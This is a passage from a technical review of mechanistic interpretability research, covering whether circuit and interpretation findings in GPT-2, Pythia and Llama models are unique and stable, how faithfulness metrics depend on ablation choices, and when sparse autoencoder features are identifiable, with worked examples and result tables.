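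The axioms don't make the interpretation unique. For the "A or B" network, one interpretation reads only A (α returns A, and γ writes A's value and sets B to 0) and describes the network as copying its input and then outputting the copy. It satisfies all four axioms with zero error, as does the corresponding interpretation that reads only B. Palumbo and colleagues recognise a related problem in networks with parallel branches, where a wrong description of one component may go unnoticed because a redundant component compensates for it. They sketch a stronger axiom that replaces arbitrary sets of components at once, but nobody can check it efficiently in its current form.

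The axioms also do not cover inputs outside the test distribution. The parser made no errors on about 80,000 random formulas with ten clauses, so its failure rate on such formulas is unlikely to be above roughly 1 in 27,000. It could still fail every time on some rare type of formula, and a guarantee for every input requires a proof.

When several interpretations pass, an analyst could rank them by other qualities, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide a philosophical basis for doing so. They define a mechanistic explanation as model-level (about the network itself), ontic (about things that really exist inside it), causal-mechanistic (tracing the steps from cause to effect) and falsifiable. They also connect understanding with compression, because a good explanation is shorter than the data but still lets us reproduce or predict them. They add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is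 shorter than the original but explains nothing. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), develops an account of explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another, and uses them to compare interpretability methods.

Compression, generalisation, falsifiability and faithfulness to the network's internal steps are reasonable criteria for an interpretation, but neither simplicity nor a preference for small circuits can decide between reading A and reading B. The criteria can also conflict. In the 2-SAT network, the lists are simpler but the trees are more faithful, so their ranking depends on the analyst's judgement of how much weight to give each criterion.

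### Comparing two models without interpreting either

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid the choice by asking whether two models share an interpretation, whatever it is. If a large model shares one with a small model, analysts could study the small model and apply the results to both.

An implementation of an interpretation is any network that the interpretation describes correctly under a permitted class of alignments. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations. To measure degrees of equivalence, Sun and Toneva use d_interp, the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any network in either set to the nearest network in the other.

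The definition only works at a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if each model may be described at any level, all models with the same outputs share an interpretation, because a description that only lists the output for each input is true of all of them.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples a few:

1. Find components that the behaviour doesn't depend on, and alter them to make variants of each model. The variants should all have the same interpretation as the original.
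2. Draw two variants of model 1 and two of model 2.
3. Take one variant of model 1. Score 1 if its activations are at least as similar to those of the other variant of model 1 as to those of a variant of model 2, and 0 otherwise. Do the same starting from model 2.
4. Repeat n times, add up the scores to get s, and report 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error. If the two models share an interpretation, a variant is equally likely to be closer to either model, so s/n and the result are both about 1. If the models differ, every variant is closer to its own sibling, so s/n is 2 and the result is 0.

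However, the result is also 1 if comparisons starting from model 1 always score 1 and those starting from model 2 always score 0. This can happen if model 1's variants are nearly identical and model 2's are scattered widely around them. The two models would then be easy to tell apart. The formula hides this difference, but reporting the two totals separately would reveal it.

### What the theorems guarantee

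Sun and Toneva offer an upper and a lower bound on d_interp in terms of d_repr, the distance between the two models' activations:

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Here κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, and Δ limits how far the models' outputs differ. Each δ limits the error when a linear map predicts a model's activations from its outputs, or vice versa. The term ω covers information lost in going from circuits to activations, and L measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect the activations.

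The upper bound is informative only when κ is small. A useful interpretation usually leaves out most of a network's detail, so it has many different implementations and tends to have a large κ. Sun and Toneva accept that similar activations are then only weak evidence that two models share an interpretation.

A more serious problem is that the lower bound, as stated, is never above zero, so any distance satisfies it. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that d_repr is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, which means the bound's numerator is never positive. The lemma holds because one model's activations can be mapped to the other's through the outputs, where the two linear steps add at most δ₁ and δ₂ to the distance and switching models adds at most Δ. The case for Congruity therefore depends on the experiments.

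### What the experiments found

The most convincing experiment uses networks whose algorithms are known. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of each to follow the same algorithm, with two to six layers and very different widths. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also measured partial similarity. High congruity didn't merely reflect a shared architecture, because the variants differed so much in size.

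The second experiment used the IOI task on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one throughout the Pythia family. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by patching heads outside the circuit, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could produce the same pattern. A harder test would use two models of one family with different circuits, or models of different families with the same circuit. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only speculate about the reason.

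They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech from examples and predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which fits the idea that predicting these depends mostly on grammar. For articles and prepositions, it was no different from the average. The overall score is hard to interpret because different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 in the first experiment. Scores from different tasks evidently aren't on a common scale, so 0.48 doesn't show that next-token prediction is half like identifying parts of speech.

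Sun and Toneva acknowledge that even a perfect score wouldn't show what the shared interpretation is. Someone still has to interpret one of the models, and any mistake in that interpretation would carry over to the other.

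## Circuits in GPT-2 and Llama under resampling

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate, like an average height computed from a sample of people, and measure how much it changes when the prompts or settings change. Researchers usually publish a circuit found with one set of prompts and one choice of settings. The paper covers GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a Meta model with about a billion parameters) and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks are IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

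### From the effect of one edge to a circuit

These circuits consist of edges. An edge is a connection through which one attention head or MLP reads the output of an earlier one, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. To measure the effect of an edge e, the researcher needs a clean prompt x, a corrupted prompt x′ (for IOI, the same sentence with other names) and a measure Y of the output, such as the logit difference. The effect is

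S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

where Mₑ(x) is the value that the edge carries on prompt x. The first term comes from a run on x with this one edge patched, and the second from an ordinary run on x. If patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.1, the effect is −0.4.

A typical discovery method then works in three steps:

1. Compute or approximate S for every edge on each of N pairs of prompts.
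2. Average the results for each edge, Ŝ(e) = (1/N) Σ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′), to estimate its mean effect over all prompts of this kind.
3. Select a circuit, for example by keeping the edges with the largest averages that also connect to the output.

Exact effects take two runs of the model per edge and pair, which comes to about 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small and 100 pairs. Most researchers therefore approximate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the edge's value by the gradient of the output on the clean prompt:

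S(e, x, x′) ≈ (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · ∂Y/∂Mₑ

This fails where the output is flat near x but changes further away, the same problem that led to integrated gradients for input attributions. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted case. One variant interpolates between the inputs and another between the activations. A third, clean-corrupted, needs less computation because it uses only the two endpoints.

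Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects for GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Because the effects are exact, this variation comes from the model. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds more noise. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI had positive EAP-IG scores in some of ten samples and negative scores in others.

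Averaging reduces this variation. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. But even small errors can change which edges are selected. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one can be included in the circuit. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the weaker edge is selected on nearly a quarter of datasets when the standard error is 5%, and on more than a third when it is 10%. Among tens of thousands of edges, there can be many such near-ties.

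### How much the circuits overlap

The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two circuits with edge sets E₁ and E₂ as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(E₁, E₂) = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Two circuits of 20 edges that share 10 have 30 distinct edges in total, so they score 10/30, or 0.33. To exceed 0.8, they must share at least 18, which gives 18/22, or 0.82. A score of 0.33 is far above chance, since two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would almost never share an edge.

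Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts in three ways. In the bootstrap, they drew prompts from the dataset at random, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size, which repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them. They did this 100 times and reran the whole pipeline each time. They also generated new datasets of the same kind and, separately, paraphrased the prompts. The mean Jaccard index between circuits from EAP-IG was as follows.

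| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
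| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The overall means are 0.561 under bootstrap, 0.790 on new datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. Oddly, resampling old prompts changes the circuits more than writing new ones does, even though a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset. Méloux and colleagues take the result to mean that sampling noise changes individual edges while the general mechanism survives rewording. But the experiments may differ in other ways. On IOI, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment and on only 15% with new datasets, so I would not read much into the gap between the columns. The bootstrap results still show that a different draw of prompts can replace many of the edges.

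Changing the settings had even larger effects in some cases. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven configurations with the most typical one, which had 28 edges. The configuration that took the median over prompts instead of the sum, and patched with corrupted activations instead of averages, gave a circuit of 10 edges. It shared three edges with the typical circuit, out of 35 in the two combined, for an overlap of 0.086. On IOI, the clean-corrupted variant shared one edge with the typical circuit, for an overlap of 0.071. In GPT-2 small, they also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, and the resulting circuit depended on the amount of noise.

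Their main recommendation is to report such figures with every circuit. They suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and otherwise adding a caveat about its structure. They stress that this threshold is tentative and needs wider discussion. In the table above, only GPT-2 small on agreement meets it under bootstrap. The threshold is also stricter for small circuits. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges score 6/8, or 0.75, and several of the IOI circuits in Llama had only six or seven edges. Reporting circuit size with the index would help readers judge it.

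### Unstable and non-unique circuits

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which more data can't resolve. Some of the instability may come from small samples or crude approximations, both of which researchers can improve.

A high Jaccard index is evidence that a result is reproducible, but not that it is unique. In the "A or B" network, an algorithm that always tries to delete A first returns the circuit {B} on every dataset, with a Jaccard index of 1, although {A} is just as faithful. Conversely, a network may have one best circuit that an algorithm misses in a different way each time because its scores are noisy.

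The Llama results probably reflect both non-uniqueness and circuits that explain the behaviour poorly. On Greater-Than, six of the seven configurations produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of inputs, even though some of these circuits have few edges in common, which looks like non-uniqueness. On IOI, all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. These circuits mostly fail to explain the behaviour, so we can learn little from their differences about how many good explanations exist.

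### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Changing the settings can also change the task a circuit must perform. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates this with the IOI circuit. Its reported faithfulness of 87% comes from replacing whole heads with their averages, and only at the token positions where the circuit doesn't use them.

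Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Ablating edges at specific token positions, which most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claim, gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Patching with activations from another prompt gave lower scores than patching with average activations, and ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Some combinations produced scores below zero.

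Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The second gives their circuit a substantially higher score and shows that scores vary widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The first method's result looks good partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

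Some of these choices have a right answer. As Miller and colleagues point out, a circuit that consists of edges should be tested by ablating edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, rather than only the selected edges, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy in Pythia models by up to 85 percentage points.

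The choice between zero ablation and patching has no single right answer. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. It computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Patching replaces them with an identical copy, so the edge seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes them, so the edge seems essential. Three automated methods had appeared to make mistakes on networks of this kind, but their results matched perfectly when Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit that fits the ablation in use.

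They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until someone also specifies the ablation and the metric. For the IOI circuit, zero ablation is appropriate if we want to include whatever decides that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation is better if we take that decision for granted and want to know how the model picks the name.

This changes how we should interpret the low overlaps in Llama. Two circuits found with different ablations may differ because the ablations measure different effects. But EAP and EAP-IG are meant to approximate the same effect, so if switching only between them changes the circuit, at least one of the two circuits is wrong.

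### Null hypotheses for published circuits

A score such as 87% also needs something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces five statistical tests for existing circuits. It applies them to two circuits in compiled transformers, where the correct circuit is known, and to four that researchers found by analysing trained models: the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, an induction circuit (which continues repeated sequences) in a two-layer transformer, and the Docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation, in a four-layer transformer.

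| Test | Null hypothesis | Result that favours the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Null stands |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores | Null stands |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a random added edge, over 90% of the time | Null stands for every edge |
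| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Null rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Null rejected |

Both compiled circuits passed the first three tests, the strict ones. None of the circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of inputs, and the others on 3% to 10%. Of these circuits, only the induction circuit passed the independence test. It also passed the minimality test, which the IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed. The paper is inconsistent about the Docstring circuit, which is counted as minimal in the main text although, according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges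 and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

The two flexible tests gave better results. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four circuits harmed the model more than removing random edges from the rest of it. Docstring failed this test when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model.

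Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. That is fair, but the strict tests take as their null hypothesis that the circuit is good, so a test with little data can pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every input fails, while one that scores far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the rest passes. Researchers should report a measure of distance alongside the equivalence test.

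In the removal tests for IOI and Greater-Than, patching every edge in the model did less harm than patching only the circuit, but this didn't happen with zero ablation. A large drop after removal is therefore poor evidence for a circuit unless it also appears with a different type of ablation.

### Whether a stable core remains

Méloux and colleagues concede that the Jaccard index, which counts every edge equally, could be low even when circuits share a stable core of important edges. Their data offer limited evidence of such a core. They collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying all the settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, so the circuits all came from the same small part of the network. But only 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and a handful in more than 80%. The most common edge, which connects the MLP in the second-to-last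 layer to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues make a stronger case that circuits are unstable. In their task, the model must copy a token from earlier in a meaningless sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the tokens are in ordinary text and used ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time as long as the output stays close to the full model's. This gave 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits from repeated runs on fresh sequences with equally common tokens had a mean Jaccard index of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. In the four larger models, each circuit still recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, so the instability there can't be explained by circuits that don't work.

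Bayat Makou and colleagues then sorted the edges by how many of the five frequency conditions they appeared in. Edges that appeared in only one condition rarely recurred in repeated runs and did nothing by themselves. When the researchers added these edges to the core that all conditions share, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition the edges came from. So edges that seemed specific to rare words, for example, were nearly as useful for common ones. A core of edges that most conditions share recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. Swapping activations between conditions also indicated that the model processes rare and common tokens in the same way.

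Such a negative finding could mean that the tests are too weak to detect a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, ablations had confirmed that the two rules use different components, and the tests detected the difference.

The result depends on which edges count as the core. Edges present in all five conditions recovered 71% of circuit accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest, so the 99% figure comes from the looser standard of counting edges present in most conditions. Moving ACDC's threshold by one step also made the circuits two to three times larger or smaller. I think there is good evidence that these models use one copying mechanism regardless of token frequency. The evidence doesn't establish exactly which edges belong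 to that mechanism, and a paper that names particular edges still has to show that they recur.

### Voting over resamples

Several methods now build resampling into the search. Nikankin and colleagues bootstrap the edge scores and discard edges whose sign is inconsistent (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. A vote over three runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

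Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset independently with probability p.
2. Run the discovery method on what is left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and estimate the share of runs that include each edge.
4. Label an edge "in" if that share is above a threshold τ with high confidence, "out" if the share of runs without it is above τ, and abstain otherwise. The circuit consists of the edges labelled "in".

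The theorem says that the labels "in" and "out" stay the same if someone inserts, deletes or replaces up to r prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Reaching r = 59 with the same τ requires a deletion rate of about 99%, which is practical only for large datasets.

This formula holds because changing r prompts has no effect on a run that deletes all of them, which happens with probability pʳ. The share of runs that include an edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. A share that starts above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ, and solving for r gives the formula.

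But staying above one half is weaker than what the theorem states, because the label "in" requires a share above τ. Suppose a discovery method includes an edge whenever at least one of six particular prompts survives the deletion. With p = 0.6, this happens in 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3%, of runs, so the edge is "in". If someone removes one of the six prompts, the share falls to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2%, and the method abstains. One edit has changed the circuit, although r is 1. The formula does guarantee that the edge keeps its majority, which is still useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the set of certified edges stays the same.

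On GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying method, the certified circuits matched the ordinary ones at 100% accuracy with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. Because the runs shared calculations, the procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single run. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each language task and reported the best configuration, so the reductions in edges may be somewhat optimistic. Certified circuits rediscovered on different data generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, but that comparison used image classifiers. The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, whereas some of the lowest overlaps in Llama came from changes to the settings.

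Voting on each edge separately can fail when a network has redundant pathways. If half the runs on the "A or B" network return {A} and the other half {B}, every edge appears in 50% of runs. The certified method abstains on all of them and leaves an empty circuit, which fails at the task. Publishing the abstentions would at least warn the reader. Méloux and colleagues propose reporting a probability distribution over whole circuits, with the bootstrapped circuits as a first approximation. For this network, the distribution would put half its weight on {A} and half on {B}, showing that every run had kept one of the two.

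## Sparse autoencoders and whether their features are unique

The circuits discussed so far consist of attention heads, MLPs and the edges between them. These are poor units if networks store features in superposition, so some researchers build circuits from features extracted with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. The question of uniqueness then applies to the features too, because if they change from one training run to the next, so does any circuit built from them.

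### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network has to keep track of three properties of the text. It can give each property its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the properties present, so it is (1, 0) when only property 1 is present. A later layer can read a property by taking the dot product of the activation with that property's direction. In this case, the dot product is 1 for property 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so the result is exactly 1 for property 1 and 0 for the others. The individual neurons are harder to read because the first one responds to all three properties.

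If properties 1 and 2 occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The first two are still the largest, but each is half what it would be if its property occurred alone. If all three properties occur, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and others made this argument in 2022 with a small autoencoder. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of such a model, which are tight when features are very sparse.

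### What an SAE computes

An SAE tries to work back from the activation h to the features:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, produces a long list f with one number for each entry in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of W_dec, which are the dictionary's directions, in proportion to f. A common training objective, as given in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), is to minimise the average of

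‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in f. A larger λ makes activity more expensive and f sparser. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and simply keep the k largest entries.

Researchers call a dictionary entry a latent. A term distinct from "feature" is useful because it's an open question whether the latents an SAE learns are the features the network represents.

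An SAE can have exactly the right dictionary and still compute the wrong latent values for an activation. In the example, an SAE that uses a₁, a₂ and a₃ both to encode and to decode recovers any single property perfectly, but no encoder of this form gets every pair right. Latent 2 would need to have the same value whether property 2 occurs alone, with property 1 or with property 3, so it could not respond to a₁ or a₃. But a₂ = −(a₁ + a₃), so a linear unit that does not respond to a₁ or a₃ does not respond to a₂ either.

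### When a sparse code is unique

The theory that could justify SAEs is older than they are. In classical dictionary learning, h = Dz, where D is a matrix with one column per feature and z is a code with at most k non-zero entries. If D is known, the code is unique whenever

2k < spark(D)

where spark(D) is the number of columns in the smallest linearly dependent set. The proof takes two lines. If two codes z and z′ gave the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, and any set of fewer than spark(D) columns is independent, so the difference must be zero.

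In the example, any two directions are independent but the three together are not, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only k = 1. With k = 2, different codes can give the same activation. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both give (0.5, 0.87). Most SAEs forbid negative entries, which removes the ambiguity in this example. In a space of 768 dimensions, randomly chosen directions have a spark of 769, so the guarantee covers up to 384 active features. However, it applies only to exact activations. SAEs reconstruct activations with some error, and two very different codes may produce nearly the same activation.

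A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, deals with this. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z and some small δ. Applied to the difference between two codes, it says that codes far apart must give activations about equally far apart, so a small error in the activation can't hide a large change in the code. Nobody can check the condition directly for a large dictionary, because it covers every combination of columns.

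*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that without some condition of this kind, even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't determine which latents are active. For some dictionaries, every sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs could therefore have all the same directions but activate different ones on a given sentence. This matters for scoring SAEs because, according to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some decoder direction is close enough to it, and they don't routinely test single latents by intervention.

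### When the dictionary is unknown

An SAE has to learn the dictionary D as well as the codes. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing theorem to this case. Suppose two dictionaries both make k-sparse codes unique and reproduce the same data exactly with k active entries per code. If the data contain enough different combinations of features, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scaling of their columns.

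The theorem guarantees that some set of k × C(d, k)² codes is enough, where d is the size of the dictionary and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of its d entries. This comes to 940,800 codes for a toy problem with 16 features, 3 of them active, and about 10¹⁹⁴ for an SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. No dataset of real text could supply that many. The theorem's number is sufficient but not necessary, and Song and colleagues recovered the toy dictionary well from 50,000 examples.

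Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the other conditions. This training fixes k and reduces the reconstruction error, and they say it also encourages the encoder to recover any sparse code from the activation that the decoder produces from it. The last claim is doubtful because training compares activations with their reconstructions and does not compare codes. The example with three directions also shows that an encoder of this form cannot always recover every sparse code, even when the dictionary is right.

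Nelson and colleagues prove a result that is closer to practice because it requires the isometry condition only for the latents active in either of two randomly drawn inputs, which researchers can estimate from a trained SAE. If two SAEs meet this condition and both have a reconstruction error of at most ε, then their dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, within bounds that shrink to zero as ε does. The theorem also requires that, for every feature, some pairs of inputs share only that feature, and that the strengths of the active features vary.

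Real activations and ordinary SAEs may violate most of this:

- Standard SAEs allow only positive entries, so their dictionaries often contain both a direction and its near-opposite, which badly violates the isometry condition.
- Some features never occur without another one, so no two inputs have only the narrower feature in common. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines full recovery of the true features in a model where they are all independent, which rules such cases out.
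- The reconstruction error is well above zero.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the assumptions fail, so its output does not show that they have failed.

Nelson and colleagues tried to fix the problems one at a time. They allowed negative entries, then added a penalty for violating the isometry condition, then replaced the encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. They tested each version on synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160m. The table shows how well runs with different random seeds agree. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched directions, and code overlap is the Jaccard index of the two runs' sets of active latents.

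| SAE version | Synthetic: dictionary similarity | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative entries allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full set of changes gives almost perfect agreement on synthetic data and slightly worse agreement than a standard SAE on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues attribute the Pythia result to the training process, since the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error there. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations don't consist of 4,096 fixed directions with 40 active at a time, in which case there may be no unique code to find. The results are consistent with both explanations.

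### Absorption

Even with plenty of data and perfect training, the objective can favour the wrong latents. Suppose a network represents "begins with S" and "the word is *short*" by perpendicular unit vectors s and t. The activation is then s on "sun" and s + t on "short", which also begins with S.

An SAE with one latent for s and one for t activates both on "short", so the penalty ‖f‖₁ is 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE can instead replace the latent for t with a merged latent that points along (s + t)/√2. Only the merged latent is then active on "short", with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the input perfectly, so the merged version has the lower loss. An ordinary encoder can implement it by reading the latent for s along s − t, which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short".

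The result is a latent that looks like a detector for words beginning with S but fails on "short". This is called feature absorption, and Chanin and others described it in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words beginning with L that may stay inactive on "lion". Someone who read only the latent's most typical examples would miss the exceptions. Training a TopK SAE also favors merging, even without the penalty, because merging frees one of the k places for another latent.

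Absorption also shows that uniqueness doesn't guarantee correctness. In this example the merged dictionary is sparser because it uses one latent per word, so SAEs trained with different random seeds could all converge on it. Their features would then match perfectly but contain the same error.

An SAE can merge features even when neither implies the other. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. A larger dictionary therefore gives the SAE more opportunity to merge features.

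### The size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs of different sizes find the same latents. They used eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed.

Adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one usually improved reconstruction if the latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE, which suggests that the smaller SAE lacked some information. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest, which has 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the error of the 768-latent SAE rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while that of the 1,536-latent SAE rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.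 Latents with a similarity above 0.7 mostly repeated information the smaller SAE already had, so adding them worsened reconstruction unless they replaced their counterparts.

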